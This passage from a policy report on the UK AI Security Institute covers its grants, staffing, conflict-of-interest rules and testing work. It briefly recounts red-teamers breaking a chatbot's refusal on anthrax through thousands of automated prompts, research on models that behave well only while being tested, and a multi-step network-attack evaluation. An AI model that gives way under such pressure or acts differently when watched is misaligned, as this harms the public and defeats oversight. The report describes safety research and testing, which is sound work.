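That may be one reason why there has been no second round. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised one for the summer. By August a notice on the scheme's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, called a similar programme "unlikely" in 2026 without giving a reason, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. Irving's departure and the move to the Cabinet Office could also have contributed. No new scheme appears to have opened in 2026, even after the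 Treasury announced the extra £120 million in October.

### One project from call to result

One grant went to a team at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, which studies whether AI models can detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test might behave well only until the test is over, which would make the AI Security Institute's own findings less reliable.

The call was for research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try to. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping won a grant to work on both. AISI's *How to apply* listed deadlines of 10 September 2025 for proposals and 15 October for full applications, with decisions due by 19 November. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced the award on 10 February, nine days before AISI published the full list.

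The money came from DSIT and pays for five people to work full-time for two years. The ELLIS Institute did not state the amount. If it was within the usual limit of £1 million, that is at most £100,000 per person per year. The scheme also offers computing credits and regular contact with a research sponsor, but the announcement does not specify how much of either the team receives.

In return, the team promised to release everything openly, including benchmarks for measuring test awareness, methods for detecting it inside a model, and code for reducing it. It also plans to publish recipes for "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. The team does not appear to have published any results from the grant yet. It has until early 2028, so it is too early to judge whether the Alignment Project picked well.

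Other winners got different terms. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers would each receive $165,000 (about £90,000 if the figure is in Canadian dollars) for one year, with an option to extend for another. Their money came through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, rather than DSIT. An Alignment Project grant can therefore fund a small team for two years or give one professor a modest top-up, depending partly on which backer pays.

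### How much of it went to London

The published lists allow a proper count for only one of the three schemes, the Systemic Safety Grants. Taking the first organisation named for each project as its leader gives this result:

| Leading organisation | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| London | 5 | 25% |
| Rest of the UK | 14 | 70% |
| Unclear | 1 | 5% |
| Abroad | 0 | 0% |

The London projects belong to the Alan Turing Institute, Queen Mary, Imperial and King's College London, which has two. University College London is a partner in a project led from Southampton. The list does not give the location of Newton's Tree, a company working on the oversight of language models in medicine, so it is unclear whether its project counts as a London one. Oxford won three grants and Edinburgh two. The rules barred foreign organisations from leading projects, but two projects have partners in Canada or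 Australia. The list does not give the size of each award, so London's share of the money could be well above or below a quarter.

There is no list of Challenge Fund grants to count. The Alignment Project's announcements mention winners in eight countries but do not break them down by country or city, so they do not show London's share. At least ten of the 60 projects, or a sixth, are outside Britain. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two projects at Stanford, and the institute described a third there, one shared between Yale and MIT, and one at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. The rest of the ten are one in Tübingen and four Canadian awards made through CIFAR.

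British grants to researchers in Germany can benefit Britain, because a reliable way to detect test awareness would be as useful in London as in Tübingen. But this justifies the grants only as a way to fund research. Someone who wants them to build up a British workforce should prefer the rules of the Systemic Safety Grants.

### New safety researchers or new labels

The institute wanted the Alignment Project to bring new people into the field. AISI invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before" in *The Alignment Project*, a listing on the government's grants website. Some of the winners fit that description. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and they will apply the same theory to AI systems. Bei Jiang of Amii will use statistical methods for rare events to estimate how often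 language models fail in ways that ordinary testing misses. An earlier Systemic Safety Grant paired the philosopher Ruth Chang with the roboticist Nick Hawes, who appears in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

A sceptic might say that academics are describing their existing work in the funder's terms. Eva Silverstein of Stanford had helped to develop a new method for training AI models before she won a grant to test it on a larger scale. The method behaves more predictably than the usual ones, which could help with safety, but it might also interest people who only want to train models faster. Coventry University's project on synthetic data for self-driving cars would fit in an ordinary engineering programme. The Tübingen researchers already worked on AI safety, so their grant expands an existing safety group rather than moving researchers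 into safety from other fields.

The institute required proposals to the Challenge Fund to offer research that "would not otherwise occur". But applicants vouch for this themselves, and few would admit that they could do the research without the money.

I would not be fair to the scheme to treat relabelling as pure waste.

If an existing theory turns out to explain how models become misaligned, it hardly matters that its inventor already had it before the grant. But 60 projects do not amount to 60 new safety researchers, because an economics professor who spends a tenth of the week on alignment for a year is still mainly an economist. The most likely new recruits to the field are the PhD students and postdoctoral researchers whom the professors pay from the grants, and the institute does not appear to have published how many there are.

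### Company money

OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also back the project, and the institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) linked the new money to questions about "digital sovereignty", meaning how far a country depends on foreign technology companies. A more specific worry is that companies could steer the research towards subjects that suit them, or discourage findings that don't.

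OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection and only pays for more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates support this, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI's grant became public. At the average award, the money would cover about 12 projects that might otherwise have gone unfunded.

This answer does not cover Anthropic, a backer since the launch. Under the scheme's rules, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". The institute has not said whether Anthropic scored any. Members of the advisory board, which guides the direction of the research, also have links to interested parties. Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, one of the winners. There is no evidence that any of them helped to choose the projects. The institute told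 applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but this assurance would be easier to trust if it published who had stepped aside from which decisions.

The grant terms are weaker on publication. In AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants asked twice whether they would need approval to publish. The institute replied that it would depend on the project and the funding source, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. A researcher who finds an embarrassing flaw in a company's model should not have to wonder whether that company has a say in publication. Recipients own what they invent, but they must give the Alignment Project a free licence that it can pass on to others, which could include the companies. This is arguably good for safety research, since the companies are the ones who need to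 use it.

The co-funding seems a smaller threat to the institute's independence than its need for access to models. The £5.6 million goes to outside researchers and equals less than a tenth of the institute's annual budget. The red team could work as before without OpenAI's money, but not without its models. Refusing the money would also leave less for safety research, and Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, doubted that spending on safety could keep pace with the industry even with the companies' help. A guaranteed right to publish would solve most of the problem with co-funding and cost nothing.

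### Whether short awards can support a career

The institute gave applicants confusing advice about project length. It recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for the rest, while the default on the scheme's website was one year. The Tübingen team got two years from DSIT, so the shorter recommendation was not binding.

Even a year is short for anyone who has to hire. One applicant pointed out that projects were supposed to start within about two weeks of the funding agreement, which left no time to recruit. The institute replied that teams could build recruitment into their timetable and start later if necessary. Its other answers also favoured people who already had secure jobs:

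- A grant could pay a PhD student for work on the project, but not for a full four-year PhD.
- It could not pay for training, because the institute expected teams to have the skills already.
- If the lead researcher moved to another university, the funding agreement would end.
- Career changers could apply, but were less likely to succeed without evidence of relevant work.
- Independent researchers could apply too, and the institute would usually try to find an organisation to manage the grant for them.

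Most of these rules are reasonable for buying a piece of research. A funder with one year's money cannot promise four years of wages, and a professor with a permanent post still has a job when the project ends. The rules are much less suitable for turning a young physicist into an alignment researcher. The physicist would need time to learn the field and some confidence of finding a job in it afterwards, but a one-year contract means looking for the next one after about six months.

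The gap between grant rounds makes this worse, because someone hired in March 2026 for a project of the default length will need new funding by March 2027, and the institute has not yet opened the scheme that might provide it.

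## Where the researchers come from, where they go, and the effect on London

Many of the institute's own researchers are on two-year contracts and, like grant holders, will soon need another job, so most of the people it hires will eventually work elsewhere. Whether London gains depends on what they would have done without the institute and where they go afterwards. The institute does not appear to publish its staff's previous employers, a turnover rate or the destinations of leavers, so the public evidence is mostly about named people, who tend to be more senior than their colleagues.

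### Who arrives

The Star describes the institute's staff as a mixture of people from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026), an advert for its Model Transparency team that closed on 7 June, tells candidates that their colleagues would include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Neither source gives numbers, and a recruiter has an obvious reason to mention the most famous employers.

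Universities are the most common source of the recruits whose names are public. Gal and Summerfield came from Oxford and Krueger from Cambridge. Irving and Leung came from companies. Leung told TIME (2024) that the move was worth a big pay cut because a body that represents the public should make the decisions about governing AI.

Many careers don't fit one category. Alexandra Souly of the red team could be counted as coming from a university, a safety group or a company. She studied mathematics at Cambridge and machine learning at University College London, according to MATS's *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*. She was also an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California and a software engineer at Microsoft.

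Beaumont is the best-known arrival from the intelligence agencies. His official biography, *Interim Director*, says he ran an AI research lab and led crisis work during major terrorist incidents. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that his appointment would strengthen the institute's partnerships with the agencies. Many others could have the same background, since people who have worked at GCHQ seldom publish a career history.

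The institute has recruited from abroad from the start, and its first researchers included people from three American safety groups. The institute says it also agreed with its American counterpart in April 2024 to allow transfers of experts between them.

Xander Davies, who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco, is the best-documented case. MATS's *Xander Davies* records that he had founded and led the Harvard AI Safety Team as a student, so he was already interested in AI safety and might well have worked on it in California. He is also a doctoral student at Oxford under Gal, which could have brought him to England even without the institute.

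His story doesn't show how many others made the same choice. Looking up the earlier affiliations of everyone named on the institute's papers would give a rough breakdown of where its researchers came from, but it would leave out engineers who don't write papers and people whose work is classified.

### Who leaves, and how long they stay

In early 2025 AISI listed five leaders on its website: Ilott, Leung, Summerfield, Irving and Gal. By the end of November 2026, all except Summerfield had given up the posts they held then. These are the departures with the best public record, apart from Leung, who is still vice-chair:

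| Person | Work at the institute | Left | Length of stay | Went to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Planned early research | By February 2024 | About six months | Academia and advocacy |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Social harms | By February 2024 | Four months at most | Her other projects |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Founding member | August 2024 | Over a year | Outside the civil service |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | 2025 | About two years | DSIT, then the AI Taskforce |
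| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | 2026 | About two years | Resolution |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau | Alignment | 2026 | Not public | Resolution |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | August 2026 | About a year | GCHQ |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | By November 2026 | About three years at most | Had kept his Oxford post |
| Tom Reed | Testing before release | Not public | Not public | GovAI, then 80,000 Hours |

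UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Rajkumar had spent two years in total on government technology policy. When Reed became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, he said he had tested models for the institute and then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

None of the known destinations is a frontier AI company, but the table covers only ten people, and founders of new organisations publicise their moves more than engineers who take a job at Google. The sample is also too small to give a typical length of stay, although two years would fit the contracts.

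The only official figure on leavers covers all of DSIT, not just the institute. In an undated answer to Parliament, the department said that 148 employees had left since its records began. The question refers to the technology secretary as "her", so it was asked either under Michelle Donelan, who left office in July 2024, or under Liz Kendall, who took office in September 2025. The figure is low, so the earlier period is more likely. If so, roughly one in ten of DSIT's 1,500 or so civil servants had left in less than a year and a half. That rate is a poor guide to turnover at the institute, which is probably higher because so many contracts there are temporary.

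The institute's most serious known loss of staff is to Resolution, a new non-profit that Irving founded with Holness-Tofts, Pfau and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Other members of the institute's alignment team joined them. If the institute had 25 to 40 people working on alignment and control, Irving, Holness-Tofts and Pfau alone were about a tenth of them. These three were also the people who knew how to run its largest grant scheme.

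Resolution will have its main office in Berkeley, California, but some of its researchers are former institute staff who will work remotely from London. Irving moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area, though he wrote on naml.us that he would continue to advise the institute.

Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders acknowledged that the field is short of experienced researchers who can start new teams, and that they might make the shortage worse. They do not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring. Resolution therefore depends on other organisations to train its future staff, and the institute is one of those it has already recruited from.

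### Stress among the staff

On 22 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the institute's staff had taken leave or had professional counselling because of mental health difficulties. The report cited four people with knowledge of the situation, according to 이 (2026), *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), a summary in the Korean newspaper ETNews. They blamed the intense testing before each new model's release and the worry of watching AI spread and improve faster than expected.

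Having four sources makes the account more credible, but "several" does not tell us the rate of mental health leave. Any employer of 200 people will have some on leave for their mental health in an ordinary year, and nobody has published figures that would allow a comparison. The explanation is still believable, because companies decide when to release their models, so testers cannot spread the work evenly over the year. In the two months before the Financial Times report, the institute had also lost its parent department, changed its director and missed an important model.

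Irving's experience was happier, and he praised his colleagues for taking AI seriously. But as chief scientist he spent much of the week advising other teams, which is a different job from running tests to tight deadlines. He still seems to expect strain in the field generally. He told 80,000 Hours that Resolution would have to plan for its staff's "psychological safety" as AI accelerates, for instance by assuring them that they would not be suddenly dismissed once machines could do their work.

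Stress can also reduce the institute's research capacity without changing its headcount. If five of its 100 technical staff were on leave because of stress, it would have 5 per cent less technical staff time. Exhausted people may leave sooner, and their replacements need time to learn the job.

### How to calculate the net addition

Some of the institute's 100 technical staff would have done similar work in London anyway, so not all of them are extra safety researchers for the city. The table shows the net addition, which is the number of safety researchers London has because of the institute, under two sets of numbers. The 100 is roughly the real figure, and all the other numbers are invented.

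| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at the institute | 100 | 100 |
| Would have done safety work in London anyway | −20 | −70 |
| Jobs these people would have held elsewhere in London, which newcomers filled instead | +15 | +10 |
| Former staff who do safety work in London and otherwise would not | +15 | +2 |
| People whom the staff trained and who then found safety jobs elsewhere in London | +20 | +3 |
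| Net addition | 130 | 45 |

The favourable estimate is almost three times the unfavourable one, although both start from the same headcount and neither rests on absurd assumptions. The gap grows if only alignment and control count as safety research. If 30 people work in those two areas, the institute would have added about 14 researchers under the unfavourable proportions.

When the institute hires a safety researcher from another London employer, the effect on the number in London depends on how the resulting chain of vacancies ends. Suppose the institute hires a researcher from DeepMind, DeepMind replaces them with someone from Apollo Research, and Apollo hires a physicist who has never worked on safety. London has gained one safety researcher, the physicist. If Apollo can't find anybody suitable and gives up, London has gained nobody. An outsider who looks only at the institute's hire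 can't tell which of these happened.

The result therefore depends heavily on what limits the number of staff at other employers. A company with money for 50 researchers and hundreds of good applicants will quickly replace a junior one. Newcomers filled three-quarters of the jobs in the favourable column. If they filled the same share in the unfavourable column, the result there would rise from 45 to about 88. Senior researchers are much harder to replace, so hiring one from another London employer is more likely to leave a gap.

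Real cases are hard to score even when much is known about them. Irving led a safety team at DeepMind, whose safety researchers were mainly in London, so his arrival probably added nobody to the city unless DeepMind replaced him with a newcomer. London then lost a researcher when he left for California. Davies counts as a gain of one, unless Oxford would have brought him over anyway. Summerfield, a neuroscientist, counts if he now works on the effects of AI because of the institute. Gal already worked on machine learning an hour away in Oxford and kept his job there, so he might count as a fraction of a gain.

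London can gain safety researchers without any gain for AI safety overall. If Davies would have done the same research in San Francisco, London has one more safety researcher but the worldwide number hasn't changed. The British government may reasonably care about having such people within reach of ministers, but a charity that wants to reduce the risks from AI might care only about the worldwide total.

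### Whether the institute drew talent to London

The institute has brought some people to London. It gives researchers from abroad a reason to come that few employers can match, and it sponsors visas for technical staff of almost any nationality. But the public evidence is mainly individual stories like Davies's, and the institute has not said how many of its staff moved to Britain for the job.

The growth of AI in London since 2023 is weak evidence for the institute's influence, because the companies had their own reasons to expand. DeepMind was in London long before then. Anthropic has been expanding quickly in Britain and signed a $45 billion computing deal with the British company Nscale in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The institute may have made London more attractive to such companies, since having government testers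 nearby is useful, but they would also want the city's researchers and customers.

A better test would compare the number of safety researchers in London with the number in a similar city without a government institute, from a few years before 2023 until now. If London pulled ahead only after the Taskforce started hiring, that would be good evidence that the institute caused some of the difference. No such comparison seems to exist, and it would be hard to make because the numbers before 2023 were so small that two or three new organisations could double them.

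### Whether it drained universities and non-profits

Gal remained at Oxford throughout, and Krueger returned to academia after six months, so the senior academics are a poor example of a brain drain from the universities. The universities still lost some of their time, since a professor who spends two days a week in Whitehall has less time for students. But Davies's doctorate shows that government and academic work can support each other. He studies under a professor who was also a research director where he works, and he presumably gets to test models before their release, which most doctoral students cannot do.

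Universities are at greater risk of losing postdoctoral researchers and research engineers, who rarely appear in announcements. The institute's lowest technical salary is higher than what the Alan Turing Institute pays its senior research associates, so even young researchers who care little about the mission have a reason to join. Universities would have lost some of them to companies if the institute had not existed. There is no public count of how many left university posts for the institute.

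The Taskforce's early recruits from safety groups all came from California. That may have hurt safety research in the Bay Area, but it helped London. Moves from the institute to non-profits are also well documented, as Reed, Irving and the other founders of Resolution all made them. On this small sample, the institute seems to be more a source of staff for the non-profits than a drain on them.

The effect on London's small organisations might be different. A group of 15 people can lose much of its expertise when two of them leave, even if those two barely change the institute's totals. The grants offset some of the damage to universities, but they mostly fund particular projects and will not bring back a colleague who has joined the institute.

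### Whether it raised wages

The institute has probably not raised pay at the AI companies. It employs too few people, offers much less than the companies pay their most valuable researchers, and has not increased its technical salaries in cash terms since 2023. Someone who leaves a company for a lower-paid job wants something other than money, so the company would not prevent such departures by paying its other staff more.

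The institute is more likely to have raised wages at universities and charities, since it pays more than many of them. If it had forced them to compete, their salaries should have risen towards its own. The Turing's advertised pay was still well below the institute's in autumn 2026. One employer doesn't settle the matter, and public research bodies may be unable to raise pay even when they are losing people. But there is no sign yet that the institute has raised wages.

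The stronger competition for researchers may now come from America. In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders promised pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms", though they would not match the value of shares in a frontier company. Coefficient Giving, a large American philanthropic funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $108 million and will add as much as $52 million more, depending on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The whole grant is worth roughly £120 million, as much as the Treasury's extra money for the institute in October.

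Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. In July the institute was still advertising for someone to draft proposals on pay. A researcher who wants to stay in London but dislikes the £145,000 pay limit can now apply to an employer that allows remote work, can set its own salaries and already employs several former colleagues.

### Whether a senior post in government is worth more than one at a company

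When Irving moved from DeepMind to the institute, the number of AI safety researchers in London hardly changed. But the main reason he gave for moving was that he thought he would be much more useful there, which a headcount doesn't measure.

Irving argued in 2024 that technical work close to policy was even shorter of senior researchers than the rest of AI safety. His argument was about the next person to move into such work, and he added that it would be bad if everybody did the same. If a company had 20 senior safety researchers and a government had none, a twenty-first at the company would add something, but colleagues could have done the most urgent part of that person's work. The first one in government could spot a mistake that no other official would recognise.

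As an example, Irving later recalled that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in May 2024. A badly worded promise could have been useless or impossible to keep, and few people in government could have recognised the problem. In 2026 he still thought the institute was an especially good place for research directors, and invited experienced people to apply for his job.

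In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he guessed that fewer than ten people in the world could slow AI down if they all agreed to do it. Though he was talking about a slowdown, his guess supports the same case. If he is right, a scientist who can speak to even one of those people, or to someone they listen to, might achieve more than another good research team.

There are good objections. Irving concedes that some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to a frontier model's internals or training at the largest scale. A company's researchers can also help change a model before millions of people use it, while the institute can only recommend changes. And the ten people Irving had in mind may mostly run companies or govern in Washington and Beijing, where a British adviser has indirect influence at best.

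Another weakness is that a unique post is valuable only while somebody good holds it. A company with 20 senior researchers can lose one and carry on. The institute lost its chief scientist after about two years and was inviting expressions of interest from research directors in October 2026. If the argument is right, each month without a successor is a serious loss. The post's value also depends on ministers wanting advice, and Britain has had three prime ministers since the Taskforce began.

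Irving's next step complicates the choice between government and companies, because he chose neither. It does not refute him, since he left for family reasons. He wrote on naml.us that he had once believed most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged in a company, but now called that "a bad take". He thinks companies try too narrow a range of approaches. Resolution's founders added that they could more easily be "loud" from outside if they found alignment harder than the companies hoped.

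The argument is convincing for a handful of senior posts that nobody else in government could fill. It is much weaker for the average recruit. A software engineer at the institute does useful work, but the next good candidate would too, and the same engineer might be just as useful at DeepMind.

### Whether it trains staff for the companies

A final common claim is that the public pays to train researchers and companies benefit. After two years at the institute, a researcher will know how several companies' models fail and how the government looks for those failures, which is valuable knowledge to an AI company. Because the institute's contracts are time-limited, people with these skills also regularly enter the job market.

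There is little evidence that researchers often leave the institute for AI companies. The known leavers went to universities, charities, a new research organisation or other parts of government. Companies have also trained staff for the government, including the people the institute names as coming from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. A full count of leavers could change this picture completely, because nothing is public about the people most likely to have joined companies.

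Not every such move would be a loss. A former tester might persuade a company to fix its safeguards before release, which is what the institute wants. If the new job were in London, the tester would also still count towards the city's total. Training can also reach people who never work at the institute. Davies and Souly both have profiles on the website of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, presumably because they are mentors.

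A company that hires a government tester might use their knowledge of the tests to pass them without making its models safer, or to learn about a competitor's weaknesses. A tester hoping for a job at OpenAI might also hesitate to criticise its models. None of this appears to have happened, but the government has rules meant to prevent it.

### Rules on moving to industry, and Matt Clifford

People who work for the government must declare interests that could conflict with their duties and agree on how to deal with them. When Hogarth became chair of the Taskforce, he and DSIT signed a statement of the measures they had agreed. DSIT told a parliamentary committee about the general approach but kept the statement private because it was commercially sensitive.

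The business appointment rules cover the jobs researchers take after they leave, and DSIT confirmed in the same letter that the rules would apply to everyone the Taskforce appointed. Former ministers and the most senior officials have to seek advice before accepting a job, usually for two years after leaving. Less senior civil servants apply to their old department, and only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer or know its competitors' commercial secrets. A researcher who had tested both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would probably meet both conditions.

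Two moves from Downing Street to Anthropic show how the process works for senior figures. Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, wanted a job in the company's external affairs team. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments considered the decisions he had made in office, and the information and influence he might offer Anthropic (*Advice Letter*, 2025). It considered the same risks when Sunak applied to become a senior adviser there (another *Advice Letter*, 2025). In such cases, it usually advised applicants to take the job but not to use privileged information or lobby the government for two years. It could not force anyone to comply. The committee closed in October 2025, and the Civil Service Commission, which also approves the institute's exceptional appointments, took over the cases of senior officials.

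Clifford's case was different because he planned to hold both jobs at once. He had helped build the Taskforce and organise the Bletchley Park summit, and was the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. In January 2025 he also became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. A minister told Parliament that the role was unpaid and a direct appointment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025).

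In early September 2026 Clifford joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its relations with governments outside North America. He intended to stay on at ARIA, which was a customer of Anthropic. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had approved the arrangement on condition that he took no part in ARIA business where the two jobs might conflict. Anthropic said he had no involvement in ARIA's commercial discussions with the company.

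Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Three days later Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA so that his new job did not become a distraction. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) linked the decision to Onwurah's complaint, and the Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out. At the government's request, he agreed to stay on as chair until 6 November while it looked for a successor.

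Nobody alleged that Clifford had done anything wrong, and The Next Web found no evidence that he had. Critics faulted the department, which had approved an arrangement that ended five days after it became public. In the Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), committee chair Liam Byrne asked for the conflict assessment. He also asked whether ministers would review the rules on moves from senior policy roles to technology companies.

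The case is weak evidence that the institute trains people for industry. Clifford, Sunak and Booth-Smith were not researchers there, and Clifford was an entrepreneur before he advised the government. Anthropic presumably gained an understanding of politics and government from them. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy saw a danger in this, because someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company may weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution.

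Tighter rules would reduce that danger but could make it harder for the institute to hire. If testers had to wait a year before joining any company whose models they had examined, they would be shut out of most leading laboratories during that time. Some good candidates would then refuse a two-year job in government unless the institute also paid them for the year of waiting.

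## What the institute changed in Whitehall's technical knowledge

The government benefits from what the institute's researchers know only if that knowledge reaches decision-makers. In 2026 it clearly reached the Prime Minister, but there is much less evidence that it reached ordinary departments. What the institute's staff can find out also depends on the AI companies and sometimes on the White House.

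### Four tests of technical literacy

"Technical literacy" in government could mean anything from a minister who uses a chatbot to a scientist who can take one apart. A more useful definition is a government's ability to find out for itself what an AI system can do, and to act on the answer. Outsiders can check that with four tests:

| Test | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can officials test a model themselves? | They run their own experiments and publish results | A company gives them a demonstration |
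| Can they judge a company's claim? | They confirm or correct it from their own work | They repeat it in a speech |
| Do ministers get an accurate account? | Ministers pass on a finding together with the doubts about it | Ministers mention AI often |
| Does the knowledge affect decisions? | A decision changes because of a finding | A finding appears beside a decision already made |

A government can employ scientists who understand AI and still make decisions without consulting them. It can also act decisively on AI without its own expertise, by relying on what companies tell it. In June 2023, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, so it had little choice but to rely on companies.

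In May 2026 The Star reported that four experts from the institute's red team had asked a chatbot what they would need to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a step-by-step recipe. An official who had asked only once would have concluded that the safeguard worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release.

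### Mythos in April 2026

When Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, almost nobody could check whether the model was as dangerous as the company claimed. The claim might well have been true, but it was also good publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable.

The institute was the only government body outside the United States able to test the model, and it published its findings after six days. That is very little time to design a test of hacking ability, so its staff must have had most of their tests ready. They may also have had the model before the public knew about it.

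The Star describes one test that the institute used that spring on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but does not name the models. The test is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The models could complete it much faster.

A long chain like this is harder than 32 separate questions. A model that has a 95 per cent chance of getting each step right, and can't try again, will finish the whole attack about one time in five. At 99 per cent, it will finish nearly three times in four. A small gain in reliability can therefore turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and officials who saw only single-step scores could miss the change.

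The government passed the first two tests in April, at least on hacking. Without the institute, it would have had to take Anthropic's word or wait for the Americans to share what they knew. Rishi Sunak made the general case for such a body when he told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Security experts cited the findings widely, so the findings were useful outside government too. But there is no public record of a British decision that changed because of them, so the fourth test remains open.

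### How knowledge leaves the institute

The institute works with the national security agencies to identify and prepare for new threats. This is probably its most important link with the rest of government, and the hardest to assess because most of the work is secret. The institute also gains knowledge from the agencies through people such as Beaumont, who came from them.

Several security bodies now make public judgements about AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, has said that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times. The head of MI5 spoke in October 2026 about hostile actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance and biological weapons. These warnings don't show how much, if at all, the institute influenced the views of either agency.

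Jade Leung was the institute's most direct link with ministers. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported in August 2025 that she would advise Keir Starmer on AI while remaining the institute's chief technology officer. She succeeded Clifford as adviser, answered to both Starmer and Peter Kyle, and split her time between No 10 and the institute.

Findings usually pass through several layers of officials before they reach a prime minister, and each layer may simplify them or leave out a caveat. Leung had worked with the people who produced the findings, so she could explain them herself. But advising on AI took her away from the institute for part of the week and involved far more than safety. Narayan's list of Leung's achievements included an AI deal with Ukraine and the creation of AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres.

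It also depended on one person, Leung. On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back to her present advisory roles and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government had no successor ready and promised to appoint one "in due course". The next day, Politico reported the White House's request to keep new models from the institute. The Prime Minister was losing a full-time adviser who knew both the companies and the testing at a time when that knowledge was needed.

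People such as Ilott and de Zoete also take some knowledge with them when they change jobs, but they are senior and move between a few offices at the centre of government. There is no similar public record of research engineers moving to the Home Office or the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), where they could help colleagues question a supplier about its product.

The pay allowance that brought technical people into government also discourages them from moving between departments. A level 5 researcher at the institute earns at least £105,000, of which £61,620 is base salary and the rest is the allowance. Moving to another department at the same grade would cut the researcher's pay by more than 40 per cent, unless that department paid a supplement of its own.

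### The directors' letter of November 2026

On 29 November 2026, a Sunday, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter about the risks of advanced AI. He quoted from it the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, and then had it published. Their argument went roughly like this:

1. AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
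2. It is highly uncertain how far this will go. AI might eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.
3. Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and there is "no reliable evidence" that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.
4. AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", with potentially serious harm.
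5. Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is already happening.

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the institute's finding that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Doubling every five months means growing more than fivefold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate.

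The institute's staff measured the trend themselves, and it supports the argument's claim that AI's abilities are growing. It does not show that oversight will fall behind, and being good at hacking is different from being good at AI research. The third step also lacks evidence, because nobody can test a safety technique on a system that does not exist yet. Some current techniques might work on such a system.

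The fifth step is a reason to act without waiting for proof. This is sensible if responding late would be much worse than responding unnecessarily, but the same reasoning could justify action against almost any danger that develops quickly. A minister has to know how likely the danger is, and "highly uncertain" could describe a chance of 10 per cent or 60 per cent.

De Zoete and Burnikell stated their doubts plainly, and Burnham passed them on. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the Prime Minister reads out two passages, both containing the words "highly uncertain". Burnham then added in his own words that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the institute, which shows how a politician's summary can be reported as a scientific finding within hours. Burnham's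 warning of a "dangerous tipping point" was also more emphatic than the passages he had read. Still, this was a good performance on the third test, since few politicians read out the caveats.

### What Burnham announced

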